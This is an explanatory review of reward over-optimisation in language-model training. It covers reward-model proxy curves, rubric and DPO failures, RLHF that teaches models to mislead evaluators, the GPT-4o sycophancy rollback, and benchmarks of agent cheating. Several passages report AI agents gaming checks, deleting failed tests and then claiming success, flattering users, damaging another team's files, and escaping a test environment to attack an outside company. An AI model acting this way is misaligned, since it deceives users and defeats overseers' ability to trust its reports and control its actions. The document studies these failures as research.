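The model whose training text matched the ten benchmarks beat DataComp-LM's by 1.7 points on those benchmarks but lost to it by 2.1 points on the others. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law. It shows that the ten benchmarks are a worse target for broad ability than they look. All three models trained on the top 10%, so the result doesn't show whether broad ability falls as selection becomes stricter.

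Matching benchmarks therefore replaces one proxy with another, but it can still be worthwhile. A benchmark is closer to the outcome than resemblance to Wikipedia is, because the model has to answer something, much as question utility is closer to learning than salience is. DataComp-LM's filter already relied partly on benchmarks, since Li and colleagues compared several trusted collections by their benchmark results and kept the best one. But choosing among a handful of collections selects only weakly for the benchmarks, whereas ranking every document by its closeness to them selects much more strongly.

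A broader set of targets reduces the damage. Text selected for the 39 benchmarks did slightly better than DataComp-LM's on the ten benchmarks it didn't target. In smaller runs, increasing the number of target benchmarks from one to five didn't improve results on those ten, but adding more did. This suggests that broad targets favour text that is useful for more than the targets themselves. However, all the targets and tests were existing benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues also used only English text and didn't check whether the gains last through the later stages of training.

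## Experiments that increase optimisation against a reward model

Filtering experiments usually compare a few fixed thresholds, so they can easily miss the point where improvement stops. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead increased optimisation pressure in small steps, using a reward model in place of human judges. Many later experiments use versions of their design.

### A large reward model in place of people

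The experiment has three stages.

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, serves as the *gold* model. Its score counts as the true outcome.
2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scores higher as the better. The researchers train a smaller *proxy* reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.
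3. They optimise a language model against the proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and record both scores along the way.

The language model never receives the gold score, so the gap between the two curves shows how far the proxy overstates progress.

The gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment measures how well a small model copies a large one under optimisation. If the gold model has learned a human bias, such as a preference for confident answers, exploiting that bias raises both scores and looks like real progress. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated, in which case the results might not carry over to human judges.

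### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-16 the divergence is

$$\ln 16 - \frac{15}{16} = 2.773 - 0.938 \approx 1.84 \text{ nats}$$

(a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural), so d is about 1.35. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

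R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is half what the initial slope would give, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at best-of-16, the gold score would return to its starting level at about best-of-4,200. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to its starting level at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then proved accurate up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

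Larger proxy reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. A modest change in β has a large effect on the peak, which lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). Cutting β from α/2 to α/3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 55 and raise the best gold score by about 80%.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of optimisation, because the larger model started with a higher gold score. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model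 in both cases.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same change in the proxy or gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only have slowed the gold score's improvement. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, where the language model starts writing answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

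### A penalty for distance

The usual defence against such drift is the KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did little more than stopping sooner would have done. At any given distance, the penalty left the gold score unchanged and raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. If a penalty only has the effect of stopping sooner, stopping seems the better choice, because the developer has to set the penalty before training but can decide when to stop after seeing the curve. But Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results from a chi-squared penalty in their five settings, so the type of penalty matters as well as its strength.

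### Best-of-n when answering users

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes best-of-n as perhaps the most widely used way to improve a model's answers without further training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for the true reward as optimisation gets stronger, for example through more samples: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which it can't fall. If the proxy exceeds the true outcome by the same constant for every answer, best-of-n still selects the best answer, however many there are, so a gap between the proxy and the true outcome is not in itself a sign of harm.

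According to the theory in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the curve has a single turning point, so a developer can search for the best n by measuring the outcome at a few values and narrowing the range around the peak. This is a form of early stopping, but mistakes are easier to correct than in training because the developer can lower n at any time without retraining.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead tests a way to prevent the fall in performance. In its experiments, standard best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew. The paper's method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. With this penalty, performance kept improving as n grew. The paper criticises a more conservative approach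 for rejecting better answers that were only slightly unusual, but any penalty for unusual answers must carry some of that risk.

### Direct preference training and the wrong stopping signal

Many developers skip the reward model. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they train the language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

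*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that this is a different problem, because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and instead overfits its fixed set of pairs. If overfitting is the cause, the usual remedy is to stop training when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest.

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss doesn't work well in direct preference optimisation. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, and this rule picked a worse version than the best one available. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains how this can happen. The loss depends only on how the model ranks the answers in the dataset, so training can lower the loss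 while making bad answers outside the dataset more likely, which reduces the win rate. The loss is therefore another proxy, and deciding when to stop requires measuring the outcome itself, or at least a better proxy for it.

As a remedy, the 2026 paper proposes an ensemble, in which several models are trained and then combined to generate text. With three Llama models, or two models of 7 billion parameters, the win rate rose and then held steady. However, generation is slower.

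### Relabelling current answers

Fresh labels address the cause that Gao and colleagues identified. When the language model has drifted away from the answers its reward model learned from, the developer can collect new comparisons on its current answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score rises by

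$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \,\ln k$$

The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd, so most of the benefit comes early.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies 70 million and the language model 410 million. In each round, the gold model labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the language model was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, despite a weak KL penalty throughout. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at such distances if training restarted from the original language model each round. Most variants gained little after the third round, which roughly fits the formula.

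Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage must come from the extra data. But training the reward model on only the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, even though there were no more of them than in the first round. So it also matters which answers people label.

Relabelling could not repair a language model that was already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newer reward models. After such prolonged training, the model's answers varied too little for it to learn from them. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last, so it probably applies only if the developer collects new labels before the gold score peaks. Developers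 can easily guard against this problem by saving early versions of the model.

Wolf and colleagues also tested *ensembles* of reward models, reasoning that if one model scores an answer too highly, the others may not. Averaging the scores of the reward models from all the rounds did no better than using the newest model alone, and neither did averaging their parameters. With proxies of 160 million parameters, results improved a lot, both for the average and for the lowest score in the ensemble. By the fourth round, both came close to the results of pooling the labels. Ensembles depend on their members making different mistakes, so if every member has learned to give longer answers higher scores, the average and the minimum will favour length too.

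### Rewards from rubrics

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers increasingly score answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics make the target explicit, but the same rise and fall occurs.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate medical and science benchmarks, scored by both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using the stronger judge throughout training would have been expensive because it costs 20 times as much per token. On the medical benchmark, the model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was about 28% by step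 600, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On the science benchmark, its score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

The curve could fall without any drop in quality if the judge became stricter as the style of the answers changed, though not if it was always too strict by the same amount. To check for this, Yang and colleagues read the late answers and found mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the view that quality really fell. On the science task, every late answer also ran up to the length limit, so some of the steep fall there may come from answers that were cut off.

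Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores as percentages.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
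| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average of either dropout run in the table, by at least 10 points on the science task but as little as 1 point on the medical one. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't run a good judge often enough to find the peak. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still.

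A better judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge and a strong one. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92%. This nine-point difference had large effects in training. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

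The strong judge's run made the medical model's answers worse when judged without the rubric. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimisation reduces whatever the score omits. The reversal in the judges' preferences also shows how much a gold curve depends on the choice of gold standard.

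Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's rubric score, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't show when to stop. But the signal follows the rubric, so it can't reveal the rubric's faults. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

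Researchers can avoid some of the doubt about gold standards by deliberately giving the judge a known bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test bed that does this, so that researchers can study how models learn to exploit the bias during training.

### A legal model that stopped answering

When legal questions have known yes or no answers, accuracy can be measured without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 16 such tasks with a deliberately bad proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

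Accuracy did not improve early in training. On a smaller test set, it was 50%, 44% and 33% at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476. When a proxy has no connection to the outcome, optimising it produces no early gain that a developer could keep by stopping sooner.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that never commits to an answer can do at least as well on this proxy as one that does. But the model may have reached the length limit before it could answer. The instructions put the answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens, while the proxy rewarded length well beyond that. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many were probably cut off before the answer. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. Being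 cut off seems the simpler explanation, and it requires no preference for evasion. Sahoo and Shenk also trained only one model, from one random seed.

It is also unclear whether the model could still reason about law. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on about 35 answers. On the smaller test set, it gave five answers and only one was right.

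To monitor training, they computed a *rolling correlation*, the Pearson correlation between the proxy score and the true reward over the latest 128 responses. It stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02. A near-zero correlation at the start of training is a useful warning because it means that the proxy scores wrong answers about as highly as right ones, on average. A developer who saw it in the first few batches would have good reason to stop before the model lost any accuracy.

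The rolling correlation could not have shown when the collapse happened, because it was near zero both before and during the collapse. Correlation does not depend on averages, so if every response in a later window scored two points higher on the proxy and one point lower on the outcome, the correlation within that window would be unchanged. It can also give false alarms, because strong selection lowers it even while the outcome keeps improving. With 128 responses, the margin of error is at least ±0.17, so brief dips below zero mean little.

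The average true reward would also have hidden most of the damage. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40%, so the average was 0.10. Afterwards it was right about 7% of the time and wrong 4%, so the average was 0.03. Accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points, but the average reward fell by only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to +1. Counting the responses that contained an answer would have exposed the problem immediately.

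Sahoo and Shenk suggest rewarding correct answers, penalising missing ones and asking for the answer first, but they didn't test these changes.

### Approval without correctness

Ordinary training from human feedback uses two proxies. The reward model predicts human approval, and human approval stands in for a correct answer. An experiment that uses a reward model as its gold standard can test only the first. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers.

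The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice, and the other was to write a program. They then paid 35 people to check the answers, allowing three minutes for each, and 10 students to check the programs, allowing ten minutes for each. In every case, the checkers approved more of the models' work after the training, but its correctness barely changed.

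| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Wen and colleagues concluded that standard training can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

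Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a blog-track post at the machine learning conference ICLR. They examined the code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

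They then repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories for both models, a newer language model and a prompt to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't call this reward hacking because they use that term only when the true reward falls. However, a rising reward with flat accuracy would still be over-optimisation in the sense used here.

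The challenge seriously weakens the claim about standard training, at least for the story questions. Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is true of some human feedback, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. Still, the original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often their corrected model would mislead people. They also didn't retrain the programming model, whose prompts were cut too, but only in about a third of cases.

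Approval can also mislead because people give it too early. *RLHS* (2025) compared two ways of training an assistant that advises shoppers. One used feedback given immediately after the advice, and the other used feedback given after the evaluator had seen a simulation of the outcome. In a study with 200 people, the assistant trained on immediate feedback got slightly higher ratings at first, but satisfaction dropped significantly once people learned how their choices had turned out. The assistant trained on delayed feedback gave people significantly higher true utility. Evaluators can't always wait for the consequences, and a simulation of them is also a proxy, but it seems to be a better one in this case.

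### Rewards from automatic checks

Persuasive arguments can't sway an automatic check, but the check is only as good as its coverage, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows. Their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This was a good proxy for human judgement by the usual standard. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another, which was 0.63.

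The model learned to write programs that passed two tests without being correct. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58%, but the evaluator wrongly accepted only the trained model's program.

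Wen and colleagues also trained on true correctness, which for a program means passing every test (34 on average). With this more thorough check, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Even a complete set of tests checks only the result. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented working. Agents that can edit files can also cheat by rewriting the tests. Keeping the tests out of the model's reach should prevent that, but catching unsound reasoning requires a separate check.

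## Proxy failures observed in released systems

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users *sycophancy*. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

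### How the GPT-4o update shipped

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. It often tests changes separately before combining them. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

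OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no pre-release test for it. It decided to release the model based on the offline tests and user trial, despite the expert testers' impressions.

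The user trial was a weak check on this update because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should get more of them whether or not its answers are better. QUEST's simulated exam has a similar weakness.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realised that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

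OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes run an opt-in trial before release, and weigh long-term user satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

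OpenAI is less sure what caused the sycophancy than what it changed, what its tests found and why it went ahead. In the second post, it gives an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the problem because it can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

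OpenAI was more definite in the first post, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that GPT-4o became overly supportive as a result. Neither post reports training a version without the thumbs signal, so the signal's role is only a plausible hypothesis.

Two changes to a reward can each look harmless when tested alone but cause a failure together, as in this invented example. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the developer averages the two signals, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. A second change adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total. Without the feedback signal, the candid answer still scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75, and training makes flattery more likely.

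### An audit of Twitter's engagement ranking

OpenAI's posts contain no measurements of how well the updated model served its users. Outside researchers did measure what users of Twitter (now X) said they wanted. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a timeline showing the newest tweets first.

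Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users that February for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and, at the same time, the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed, using a browser extension for the algorithm's tweets. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Each participant judged both timelines, so differences between users can't explain the results.

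The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | not measured | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | not measured | −0.17 |

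Users reported that ranking for engagement made the timeline very slightly better overall but made the political part worse. A company that checked only the overall average would have missed the problem.

What people say they want is also a proxy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side in the tweets hardly changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the intended outcome includes hearing from political opponents.

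The audit compares Twitter's whole algorithm with no ranking, so it can't show which of the ten predictions caused the harm or whether a milder version would have helped. It also covers a single moment, and earlier recommendations had probably already influenced whom people followed, and therefore what the comparison timeline contained. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

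### How often released models cheat

For AI agents, the proxy is often an automatic check, and an agent may pass the check without doing the task. The AI safety company Gray Swan measures how often this happens in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. The table combines figures from both sources.

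| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

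The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a check. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is harmful but may not have involved exploiting a score. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

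The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined tried to cheat (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its tests, a model must find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. Some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked systems outside the task or probed the scoring software. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). All three OpenAI models had higher rates than both Anthropic models, the reverse of Gray Swan's result. The two evaluations used different models and tasks, so their results don't conflict, but neither supports a general ranking of developers.

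AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases, and models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This should give reliable counts of the planted shortcuts that agents take, but not of any others they find.

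Coding agents also misreport success in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests had been converted.

Developers run similar tests before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model is deceptive about coding work, how it behaves when a search tool is broken, and whether it exploits a planted opportunity to cheat on hard problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents had already tried to cheat on ExploitGym in July 2026, when they escaped their offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

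### Why a cheating rate does not identify the reward

These tests show what a model does, but outsiders seldom know which rewards it was trained on. The GPT-6 Astra card runs to more than 70 pages, and its general section on data and training takes up about one, although a separate section covers training the model's values. Without more detail, nobody outside the company can tell whether cheating earned a reward in training, came from other training data or resulted from misunderstanding the rules. AISI considers misunderstanding a real possibility, because models often described forbidden actions as allowed.

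How often a model cheats also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The experiments changed what the agents saw but left their training the same, so a large difference in cheating need not reflect a difference in rewards.

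A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. The rates alone don't show what caused the drop from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 either, since new versions usually combine several changes.

In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training a model to believe that its grader prefers one coding style. If the model then uses that style, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that the user wants the style, or simply have the style in mind after the training. The researchers therefore make the grader's preference conflict with the user's or the developer's, so the model has to choose. This helps show whether the model is seeking the grader's approval, but not which past reward led it to do so.

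### Tracing a habit to its reward

OpenAI came closer to identifying the cause of a mostly harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate of goblin mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with this personality as without it.

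The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. OpenAI also compared the reward scores of answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with creature words. Creature mentions also grew at almost the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training, and that later training on the model's own answers could have reinforced it.

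OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it did both, a drop in mentions of goblins in later models would not show how much the reward alone had contributed.

The same audit would help with the GPT-4o update. Without any new training, OpenAI could publish how often each reward signal scored a flattering answer above a candid answer to the same prompt. This would show which signals favoured flattery, but measuring their effects on the model requires training versions that differ only in the changes under test. Testing every combination of the feedback, memory and data changes would take 2³ = 8 versions. A smaller experiment could train the complete update and three versions that each omit a different change. If removing only the thumbs signal prevented sycophancy in repeated runs, that would be strong evidence that the signal contributed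 to it.

Each version would need an independent test of sycophancy at several points during training, alongside its thumbs ratings. Without these tests, the experiment could not show whether the signal was harmful from the start or helped for a while. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports with it. Such reports would be much more useful for understanding causes if they included comparisons of this kind.

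### How released systems compare with the laboratory

The GPT-4o update resembles the experiments in which training raised human approval without making answers more correct. It also fits the *RLHS* finding that early approval can be misleading. But OpenAI's posts compare only the versions before and after the update, so they can't show a rise and fall like the one in Gao and colleagues' curves. If OpenAI is right about the cause, the problem also came from a change in the mix of rewards, not just from longer training on the same mix. Stopping training sooner might then have reduced the harm without fixing the reward.

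Twitter's overall result looks more like the small improvement expected from selecting on a weakly correlated score. Weak correlation can't explain why users liked the political tweets less. Among those tweets, the qualities that attract engagement seem to conflict with what people say they want, and anger is an obvious candidate.

Released models can also improve while their developers train on imperfect rewards. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated at rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, though that model may not be a comparable predecessor. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

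Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. They describe a progression from surface features such as flattery to fabricated reasoning, then to manipulating the judge and finally to tampering with the tests or tools. Released models have shown behaviour at both ends of this scale, but AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of attempted cheating. It thinks the details of training, including training for good behaviour, have a substantial influence. AISI's finding is evidence against the claim that more capable models cheat more often, but not against the whole argument, because they may cheat equally often in ways that are harder to detect.
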